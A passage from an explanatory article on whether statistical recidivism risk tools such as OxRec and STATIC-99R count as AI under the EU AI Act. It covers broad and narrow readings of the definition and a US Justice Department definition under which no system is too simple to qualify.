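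They take the other argument more seriously. In a Cox model, people decide beforehand which facts to include and how they combine, and the computer only finds the weights. A neural network can find combinations by itself, for example that young suspects with many convictions form a separate group. Arguably only the neural network really infers, but programmers have long called the naive Bayes method in spam filters machine learning, and it too only estimates weights within a structure that people have chosen. The label seems to depend on who uses the method and why. Statisticians traditionally use models to explain, and AI researchers use them to predict new cases. By that test OxRec is closer to AI, since its whole purpose is prediction.

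Bijlsma and colleagues are also unconvinced by the inspectors' reason for excluding the other three tools, which was that people had devised the scoring rules. The Act does exempt systems that only follow rules written by people, but judging by the guidelines, this exemption seems meant for programs such as a database filter that finds last month's customers. The STATIC-99R and related tools also rest on statistical research and estimate the risk that a man will reoffend.

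A broad reading of the Act could extend it to ordinary formulas in schools, banks and hospitals, which lawmakers probably did not intend. But a narrow reading would exclude a score that can affect someone's freedom, even though the Act specifically lists that use as high-risk. The guidelines lean toward the broad reading but are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. Until it rules, regulators in the 27 member countries may reach different answers.

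The American Justice Department avoided the problem in its 2024 report by adopting a federal definition under which "no system [is] too simple to qualify" as AI. That definition suits the evidence better, because nothing in the history of these tools suggests that simple formulas do less harm. Even read broadly, the European definition covers only machine-based systems, and staff can fill in some risk tools on paper. A probation officer could add up the points by hand and send a judge the same score, from the same flawed file, without the Act applying.
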